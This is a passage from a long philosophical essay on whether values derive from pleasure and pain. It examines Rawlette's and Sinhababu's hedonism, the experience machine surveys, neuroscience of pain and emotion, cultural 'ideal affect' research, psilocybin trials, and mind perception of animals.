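The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette would say that there is nothing more for this person to find. In her *precis of the feeling of value*, a summary of her 2016 book *The Feeling of Value*, she argues that being good in itself simply means having the quality that pleasant experiences have. The idea goes back to her dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt 2008), where she says that people get the concept of goodness from feeling this quality, much as they might get the concept of red from seeing red things.

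Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". If this is right, Hume's gap between facts and values does not exist for these two qualities, because an accurate description of the experience already includes a value.

The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that no such definition can work. People can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, but not whether pleasure is pleasant, so "good" and "pleasant" must differ in meaning. Rawlette replies that the question seems sensible because "good" has several senses. Eating a whole cake may be pleasant and still be bad for one's health. She thinks it would make no sense to call pleasant feelings bad in themselves in every way, and she would suspect anyone who did of meaning something else by "pleasant". This reply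 makes her view hard to test, because anyone who sincerely disagrees counts as having misunderstood the word.

Korsgaard and Street both think that the badness of pain depends on a person's attitude to it. Korsgaard points out that pain is less horrible for someone who can stop fighting it. Rawlette answers that pain usually has two parts, a bodily sensation and a feeling of badness, which can occur separately. Some patients on morphine still feel the sensation but no longer find it bad. She doubts that the feeling of badness is just a plan to avoid the sensation, because newborns seem to feel pain before they can plan anything.

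This is a good reason to think that unpleasantness is a feeling in its own right, but it doesn't follow that the feeling is a fact about what ought to happen. *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (Carlsmith, 2022) poses a dilemma for anyone who claims to know directly that pleasure is good. If pleasure's goodness is outside the natural world, calling our knowledge of it "direct" doesn't explain how we could detect it. If its goodness is part of the natural world, Carlsmith argues, then pleasure is just another natural thing, and the gap between what is and what ought to be remains. A sound can be loud without anyone having a reason to make it louder, and Rawlette still has to explain why pleasure is different.

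### Honour, loyalty and purity

Hedonists can accept that people enjoy different things. On Rawlette's view, whatever improves a person's experience is good for that person, even if the same thing would make someone else miserable, and she counts this as an advantage of the view. If Ana is happiest alone and Ben is happiest in company, they reach the same good, pleasure, by different means.

Hedonists have a harder time accepting the values people live by. The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things* lists loyalty, fairness and integrity among the many things that, in Rawlette's view, matter only as means to better experiences. Loyalty to neighbours may be very useful on a rice farm and less useful in a city. Hedonists can therefore recommend different conduct in different places, but they would still have to say the farmers were mistaken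 if the farmers thought loyalty worth having even when it made nobody's life feel better.

The brother in the village feels ashamed to leave a murder unavenged. Sinhababu would tell him that shame is a poor guide and that he should suspend his belief that honour requires a killing. Hedonism also discounts purity. On a hedonist view, killing a cow is wrong because of the cow's suffering and the distress of Hindus who learn of it, but few Hindus would recognise that distress as their reason for protecting cows.

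*Contra hard moral anti-realism* suggests that values such as honour began as rules of thumb for making life feel better over the long run, because people who aim directly at pleasure often do badly. A herder who guarded his reputation would have suffered fewer raids, and in time he and his neighbours would have come to value reputation for its own sake. This explanation is plausible for honour among herders, but without evidence that a practice improved people's experience, it would fit almost any value, since most lasting practices make someone feel better at some point.

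### Whether pleasures have a feeling in common

Both philosophers' views require the pleasures of a cool drink, a joke and a friend's success to have something in common. The philosopher Fred Feldman thinks that pleasures have almost nothing in common as feelings, and that an experience is a pleasure because of the person's attitude to it. Sinhababu replies that looking at a lemon and looking at a sunny sky are also very different experiences, yet both are bright. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, likewise argues that hedonists should define pleasure by how it feels rather than by attitudes.

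Rawlette adds evidence from neuroscience. Physical pain and the pain of grief or loneliness share some pathways in the brain, and opiates that relieve physical pain also reduce signs of distress in animals separated from their companions. In experiments by Michel Cabanac and others, people rated physical and mental pleasures on a single scale, and their later choices tended to produce the highest total rating.

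These findings suggest that the brain handles different pains and pleasures in similar ways, as one would expect if they shared a feeling. But the findings don't rule out Feldman's view. People can also put a dollar value on both a bicycle and a haircut, and their purchases may follow those values closely, even though the values don't measure any quality the two share.

If Feldman is right, Sinhababu would accept several basic kinds of pleasure, each good in its own way. That would save hedonism but bring back much of the diversity it was supposed to settle. Suppose the pleasures of solitude and company are different kinds of good. If Ana and Ben rank them differently, they might not be able to tell by introspection who is right.

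### From one's own pleasure to everyone's

Ana can introspect only her own pleasure. Sinhababu thinks she can still know that Ben's pleasure is good, because if he has exactly the same experience, it must have the same qualities. For example, if her experience of yellow is bright and he has the same experience, his is bright too.

This would establish that Ben's experience contains the same quality as hers, but not that she has a reason to promote it. An egoist can accept that Ben's headache is unpleasant for him in the same way hers is for her, and still keep the last aspirin for herself. Korsgaard faced the same difficulty when she argued from the value of one's own humanity to the value of everyone's.

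Rawlette offers three reasons why the egoist is wrong:

- When she is in pain, she feels that anyone who could help ought to, and not just that she has a reason to help herself.
- The feeling of badness doesn't refer to any particular person who should act. Babies feel pain long before they have any idea of action. People later learn that actions can prevent pain, and this is as true of other people's actions as of their own.
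- A person is probably not a separate thing that lasts through time, but a series of connected experiences, beliefs and desires. If so, it is unclear why Ana's future pain should matter to her in a way that Ben's pain doesn't.

The first of these is the weakest, since people who feel that others ought to help may have learned to expect help. The second is incomplete, because a feeling can refer to no one in particular without implying that everyone should act. The third is more serious, but the egoist can reply that the connections between her experiences are exactly what she cares about. Memories and plans connect her to her future self but not to Ben.

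Sinhababu's later essay gives a separate argument for counting everyone's pleasure. He says that to call something good is to say that it should please every possible being with moral feelings, and that feelings, like perceptions, should be accurate. Pictures, quotations and imitations of a car's noise are accurate when they resemble what they represent. If moral feelings work in the same way, a pleasant feeling such as hope is accurate when it is about pleasure, whoever is hoping and whoever has the pleasure. This would exclude egoism, but the argument relies heavily on the comparison with pictures. Fear of a dog can be accurate because the dog is dangerous, even though the fear does not resemble the dog.

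### Whether evolution explains away the goodness of pleasure

Sinhababu uses evolutionary debunking arguments like Street's against other values, so he has to explain why they don't also apply to pleasure. He argues that natural selection made introspection accurate because animals needed to know what they were experiencing to learn about their surroundings. On his account, the belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of this accurate process.

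An animal would benefit from noticing its pain. It would also benefit from treating pain as something to avoid, whether or not pain is bad in any further sense, so that tendency looks as open to debunking as the preference for relatives.

One of Rawlette's own examples makes this problem worse. Leprosy can destroy feeling in the hands and feet, and patients injure themselves without noticing. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks with sensors that warned patients when they were harming themselves, but they ignored the warnings. A colleague concluded that the signal had to hurt. When Brand's team made it cause pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, patients switched the system off. Rawlette infers that the brain needs a signal that both informs and motivates, and that only something bad in itself can do this. However, the example also explains why pain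 would seem bad to people even if nothing were bad in itself, since people who didn't experience it that way would have gone on damaging their hands.

### The experience machine

The best-known objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone connected to it might believe she was writing a great novel or making friends while she floated in a tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to connect, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. Bramble names this as one of three objections that have left hedonism with few supporters.

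Later researchers put the question to people who weren't professional philosophers. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers found that 84 per cent of the students he asked would not connect to the machine. But some gave reasons other than a preference for reality, such as responsibilities to their families. When he asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half his life in such a machine, opinion was fairly evenly divided.

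People may also refuse because they prefer the life they already have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the case. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been connected to a machine by mistake and that their whole life so far was a simulation. They could stay and forget the conversation, or leave for their real life. He gave different groups different information about that life:

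| Real life outside the machine | Would stay | Would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| No information | 46% | 54% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

Nearly everyone chose to stay in the machine when leaving meant prison, and half chose to stay when leaving meant a rich life in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, most would have left in every case. De Brigard concludes that people are attached to whatever life they are used to. This weakens Nozick's argument, since everyone Nozick asked was used to reality.

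The results don't fit hedonism well either. More than half of those who knew nothing about their real life would have left the only life they remembered, with no reason to expect the real one to be more pleasant. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in *Nozick's experience machine: An empirical study* (2018) that fewer than a third of people would use the machine, but about half would take a pill with a similar effect on their experience. So people's choices depend partly on how strange the device seems, but many refused even the pill. Together, the experiments suggest that people differ in how much they care about reality, and that many care about it to some degree.

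This is evidence against the claim that everyone ultimately values only pleasure. It is much weaker evidence against Sinhababu's claim that people should value only pleasure. He expects people to dislike the idea, arguing that they have been wrong about morality so often that the truth would feel wrong to most of them. His position is consistent, but it means that no survey of what people value could count against it.

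### Many values

On the opposing view, people value many things for their own sake, and no one of them underlies the rest. The philosopher William Frankena listed many such things, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and honour as well as pleasure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety research, holds that no short description can capture everything people want from the future. As Turchin and Denkenberger explain, he also thinks that leaving out a single value could ruin the result, just as one wrong digit in a phone number connects the caller to a different person.

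This fits what people say about their values better than hedonism does. A woman who keeps a promise to a dead friend usually doesn't think she is doing it for pleasure. If she were told that she would feel just as good after forgetting the promise, she would probably still want to keep it.

But people could value many things for their own sake even if all those values began with pleasure and pain. Kaj Sotala proposes that values are concepts people form from situations that were rewarding in the past and come to value for their own sake. A child who enjoys being with friends may grow into an adult who values friendship even when it brings her nothing but trouble. A reader commenting on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that even if the brain's rewards are fairly simple, the values it learns can be complicated, because they also depend on everything that has happened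 to the person.

On this account, Worley could be right that values arise from valence, but Sinhababu and Rawlette would be wrong if they concluded from this that people value only pleasure. People with similar capacities for pleasure and pain could develop different values because they took pleasure in different things.

Pluralists still have to explain how anyone could know that friendship or honour is good in itself, the question that led Rawlette to hedonism. Wong and Street can answer that whether it is good depends on people, but a pluralist who believes in objective values needs another explanation. Rawlette told 80,000 Hours that if she has any doubt about her hedonism, it concerns love, because caring for another person seems to her to have a value beyond the pleasure it brings to either of them. She suspects that this is only a strong preference, natural in such a social species,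 but allows that people may be too limited to understand how love could be good in itself.

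## Whether differences in experience explain differences in values

If people come to value what they have enjoyed, then people who feel differently about the same things should end up with different values. Ana finds an evening alone restful and Ben finds it miserable. In time she may come to prize independence, while he prizes company. To explain their values in this way, someone would have to show that:

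1. Ana's and Ben's experiences really do differ.
2. The difference leads them to value different things.
3. The influence doesn't run only from values to experience. Ben might be miserable alone because he already thinks that a good life is one spent among friends.

Ana's enjoyment of solitude can help explain her values even if it has causes of its own, such as her genes, just as a fever explains why someone is sweating even though the fever has a cause. But the enjoyment must itself influence her values. If the same genes made Ana enjoy solitude and, separately, made her value independence, her enjoyment would predict her values without explaining them.

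### What tests of theories of consciousness measure

The leading scientific theories of consciousness are about what makes any brain conscious at all, which is a different question. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) compared two of them in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when her brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's supporters expect that network to be mainly at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand which results would count against each theory.

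The researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners or, in 34 patients, with electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but in the main analysis none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes recorded both. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that insensitive equipment can't explain this, because the same sites responded strongly when the pictures appeared. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while a person saw the picture, but they did not.

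Neither theory did well, but even a clear winner would not have explained anyone's values. The researchers measured where and when the brain carries information about a face, and looked for a pattern common to everyone. We might learn from the winning theory that Ana and Ben are both conscious during an evening alone, but not why only one of them enjoys it. Integrated information theory is meant to describe the quality of an experience as well as its presence, so it might one day describe how the two evenings differ. Someone would still have to show that this difference affects what they value.

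### Feelings as signals of different needs

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms start from feelings rather than perception. They think an animal learns how its body is doing through feelings. Hunger signals a lack of food and thirst a lack of water, and Solms adds emotional needs, such as the needs for care and play. He argues that the brain can't just add these signals, as in the simplest version of Worley's formula. Suppose Ana's hunger is 6 and her tiredness 0, while Ben's hunger and tiredness are both 3. Their totals are equal, but Ana needs food, and sleep can't replace it. On Solms's view, each need feels different so that the animal can tell which one to deal with first.

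Everyone has these needs, but one person may feel a need more strongly than another, and people learn different ways of meeting it. So on this theory, people who suffer more when separated from others should give more weight to family and friendship. This theory is a better start than a general theory of consciousness, because researchers could measure how strongly people feel each need and test whether their values differ as predicted.

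The main objection is that the signals might have the same effects without being felt. A thermostat responds to cold and presumably feels nothing. If Ben's brain regulates social contact more tightly than Ana's, that could explain his values whether or not it makes him feel lonely. Solms replies that feeling lets an animal cope with situations it has no ready-made response to. That may be why animals have feelings, but it doesn't show that differences in feeling cause differences in values.

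### Pain that people do not mind

Some evidence that feelings matter comes from pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't mind it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases. The first, from 1928, was a woman who could tell sharp objects from dull ones but hardly reacted when investigators pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects. In 1988, Berthier and colleagues described six more patients, who could identify a painful stimulus but did not pull away from it. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, they also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

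These cases suggest that the unpleasantness of pain, not just the sensation, makes people avoid it. But pain may have stopped bothering the six patients because they no longer cared what happened to their bodies. They also did not react to threatening gestures, and five of them did not react to spoken threats. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* similarly treats the condition as a form of detachment from oneself.

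The cause in the brain is also uncertain. Many researchers blamed damage to the insula, which helps to represent the state of the body. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the damage in the six patients often extended into neighbouring regions, and that nobody has replicated the finding. It describes a patient who still minded pain after losing much of the insula on both sides, along with other regions involved in emotion.

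Pulling one's hand away from a pin is also a drive, not a value. To learn about values, researchers would need to find out whether patients came to care less about things such as comfort or other people's pain. Even if they did, the condition is much too rare to explain why ordinary people disagree.

### Emotions made with learned concepts

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives culture a larger part in what people feel. She argues that the brain constantly infers what causes the sensations it receives from the body, using concepts learned from past experience. A person may experience a racing heart as fear on a cliff and as excitement at a concert. The body supplies a general feeling, pleasant or unpleasant, calm or worked up, and the concept makes it a particular emotion. People with different concepts should therefore have different emotions, even in similar bodily states. For example,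 the brother in the mountain village may feel shame where his sister in the city feels only grief.

Researchers who think that people inherit a set of basic emotions object that other mammals show rage and fear when experimenters stimulate particular places deep in the brain, and that a rat doesn't need a concept of anger to attack. Barrett can reply that attacking is behaviour, and that we can't infer from it what the rat feels. The disagreement is hard to settle because it is hard to know what any animal feels.

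A more serious difficulty is that many emotional concepts already contain values. The brother can feel shame only if he has learned that a decent man avenges his family. His shame may strengthen his belief in honour, but it can't be the source of that belief. Barrett's theory therefore explains how a culture's values could become part of what its members feel, but an explanation by experience has to show how what people feel produces their values.

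Values also affect which emotions people feel. *Cultural regulation of emotion* describes how the Utku Inuit tried to prevent anger by doing everything they could to avoid confrontations. It also reports that people who aim for success tend to feel happy when they succeed, whereas people who aim to avoid failure tend to feel relief. Two students with the same good exam result may therefore feel different emotions if one wanted to do well and the other wanted not to fail.

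### The feelings people want

Differences between cultures seem to be larger in the feelings people want than in the feelings they have. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai calls the feelings people want "ideal affect." She uses a questionnaire to ask people how often they actually feel excited, calm, sad and so on, and how often they would ideally like to. In two studies from 2006, European Americans wanted more excitement and less calm than East Asian Americans in one sample and Hong Kong Chinese in another. The groups did not differ significantly in how excited or calm they actually felt.

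Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, combined 124 datasets covering more than 31,000 people. They again found that cultures differ more in ideal feelings than in actual ones, and that European Americans want more excitement than East Asians do. The result held for university students and other adults, and in studies run by other teams.

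If people in different cultures valued different feelings because they had different experiences, we would expect their actual feelings to differ at least as much as the feelings they value. Tsai instead traces the feelings people value to what their culture encourages them to do. Excitement helps people who want to change their surroundings, and calm helps those who want to adjust to others. Tsai, Louie and Chen (2007) report that goals of influencing or adjusting to other people statistically accounted for the group differences in ideal feelings. These ideals may in turn affect experience. Sims, Tsai and colleagues (2015) concluded that how people want to feel shapes how they do feel, especially how often they have mixed feelings. One Hong Kong student told them, "I want to have both balanced sadness and happiness."

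Cultures also differ in how much they value happiness. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that many societies don't rank happiness among their top values, and that people in some societies don't want as much of it as possible. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) This counts against the view that all values come from a wish to feel good.

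Experience may still explain some differences between people in the same culture. In the 2006 studies, the correlation between how much people felt something and how much they wanted to feel it was at most .51, so one accounted for no more than about a quarter of the variation in the other. We can't tell from the correlation which came first. European Americans have also come to want more calm over the past two decades. Tsai and her co-authors had predicted this, and mention terrorism, financial crises, gun violence and social media as possible reasons. If they are right, stressful experiences changed which feelings people valued, but we can't use the surveys to separate the effect of stress from the effects of everything else that changed in those years.

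### Whether feelings or values come first

One way to study whether people's feelings shape their values or the reverse is to measure both twice. If today's feelings predict next month's values better than today's values predict next month's feelings, experience probably has more influence. Schwartz thinks anxious people give more weight to security, conformity, tradition and power because these values help them control whatever makes them anxious.

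Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, tested whether feelings and values predict each other by counting words for both in posts by 14,020 users of the Chinese social network Weibo, in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the Wuhan lockdown of 2020 began. People who used more positive words before the lockdown wrote slightly more about openness to change afterwards, with a standardised effect of .033, where 1 would be a very strong effect. The reverse effect was the same size. For concern for others, the effect was .032 from positive feelings to values and .043 from values to positive feelings. Negative feelings did not predict more talk of security, conformity and tradition.

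The influence therefore seems to run both ways, if it exists at all. All the earlier measurements together explained less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in later values. But word counts are probably a poor measure of values. A person's talk of openness before the lockdown predicted her talk of it afterwards with an effect of only .019. Values are supposed to last longer than a month, so the counts must mostly reflect what people happened to be writing about. Chen and Ye also describe an earlier daily-diary study in which concern for others predicted later well-being, but well-being did not predict any later values.

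### Changing experience with a drug

A stronger test would be to change people's experience and see whether their values change too. Psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin make this possible. Albert Hofmann, the chemist who discovered LSD, met a businessman who said the drug had turned him from a pure materialist into someone who cared about art, philosophy and religion. *Psychedelic unselfing* retells this story but says that people more often report moderate changes, or a closer connection with values they already had.

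Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, analysed a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers received 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg or a placebo at random. Twelve weeks later, the volunteers rated how much they had changed since that day, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased):

| | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
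|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of life | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Self-acceptance | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Concern for others | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Spirituality | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Concern with worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Religiousness | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

Among those who took psilocybin, people who felt more bliss and unity during the session reported more change. The correlation was .51 after one week and .31 after twelve. This is what we would expect if the experience itself had changed their values.

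However, psilocybin has such obvious effects that most volunteers must have known whether they had taken it, and many people expect psychedelics to change their lives. The questionnaire also asked volunteers to judge how they had changed. When the researchers used questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility both before and after the session, they found no difference between the groups. If people had really become more concerned for others, their empathy scores should probably have risen too. The trial is therefore good evidence that psilocybin makes people think their values have changed, but much weaker evidence that it changes those values.

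Earlier research had suggested that psychedelic use might change authoritarian attitudes. In *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, Simonsson, Lyons and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies, including a randomised trial with depressed patients, and found no significant change.

Beliefs about the nature of reality may be easier to change. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) questioned people before and after they attended a psychedelic ceremony. Six months later, the 122 people compared had moved away from the view that everything is physical by nearly half a standard deviation. The group may have mattered as well as the drug, since people's beliefs changed more when they had felt emotionally in tune with the others, and the strength of this effect depended on how inclined they were to conform. In a separate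 trial, 30 depressed patients took psilocybin and 29 took an ordinary antidepressant. The psilocybin group's beliefs moved further in the same direction, but the difference between the groups was significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = .041, or about .08 on the usual two-sided test).

A larger study found almost no such change. Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, followed 657 people who planned to take psilocybin on their own. Their advertisement did not mention beliefs. Participants' religious position hardly changed, and neither did their views on whether mind and body are separate. In an earlier survey, the share of nonbelievers fell from 36 to 13 per cent, but that survey had advertised for people to answer questions about belief change, so it probably attracted people with a conversion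 to report.

Even a perfect trial would not show whether the experience itself changed people's values, because psilocybin acts on the brain directly and might change values without the experience playing any part. To find out, researchers would have to give the drug to some people who are unconscious and see whether their values still changed.

### Disagreement about who can feel

Nayak and colleagues did find a change in what people regard as conscious. On a scale from −3 to +3, agreement that some insects are capable of conscious experience rose from 0.85 to 1.38 within three months. For plants it rose from 0.64 to 0.95, and for rocks from −1.19 to −0.90. The study had no control group and only 255 people answered these questions every time, so the drug may not be the cause. But the finding points to another way consciousness could explain moral disagreement, since Ana and Ben may have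 similar experiences but disagree about whether a lobster has any.

Psychologists call such judgments mind perception. They distinguish experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and joy, from agency, the capacity to plan and act. A baby has a lot of experience but little agency. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* summarises a survey by Gray and colleagues, in which people's distress at the thought of harming someone depended more on that individual's capacity to feel than on its capacity to act. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* found that people were more inclined to think torturing a creature worse than killing it if they credited it with more feeling, and more inclined to think killing worse if they credited it with more agency.

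These are correlations, but experiments suggest that beliefs about minds influence moral concern. *Animal Images Database* describes experiments that independently varied an animal's capacity to think and its capacity to feel. Each capacity made people more likely to judge that the animal deserved moral consideration. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* reports that people who see animals as having a greater capacity to feel are less willing to harm them for personal benefit.

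People's values also influence what they believe about animals' experience. People who are motivated to eat animals tend to deny that the animals can think or feel. In one experiment, people gave cows a lower moral status after eating beef jerky. So a farmer and a vegetarian may disagree about what hens feel partly because they already disagree about whether to eat them.

Suppose, though, that everyone learned the truth about lobsters. Ana, Ben and Carla each care about a lobster's pain in proportion to how likely they think it is that lobsters feel pain, and how much they think that pain counts compared with the same pain in a person:

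| | Chance that lobsters feel pain | Weight of their pain | Concern now | Concern if lobsters do feel pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 80% | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Ben** | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| **Carla** | 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Ben and Carla are happy to boil lobsters alive, and Ana objects. If scientists proved that lobsters feel pain, Ben would join Ana, because he had disagreed with her only about the facts. He would then disagree with Carla, who would still be happy to boil them. If scientists proved that lobsters feel nothing, Ana would have no reason to object, and all three would agree. Someone who avoids lobster because her religion forbids shellfish would not change her mind in either case.

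Many disputes about animals are like the one between Ana and Carla. Hardly anyone arguing over the killing of cows in India denies that cows can suffer. The Hopi whom Brandt questioned about children's rough play with birds did not deny that birds feel pain. Knowing that hens can suffer wouldn't settle whether it is wrong to kill one painlessly after a pleasant life. The facts would probably make the most difference in disputes about insects, crabs and fish, since people who agree that suffering matters still disagree about whether these animals suffer.

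It may be a long time before we know those facts. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. Mice can't report what they see as people can, so researchers have to infer what a mouse is conscious of from its behaviour, and they may disagree about which behaviour counts as evidence. A lobster has no cerebral cortex, so evidence about the front and back of a mammal's cortex would not settle whether boiling hurts it.
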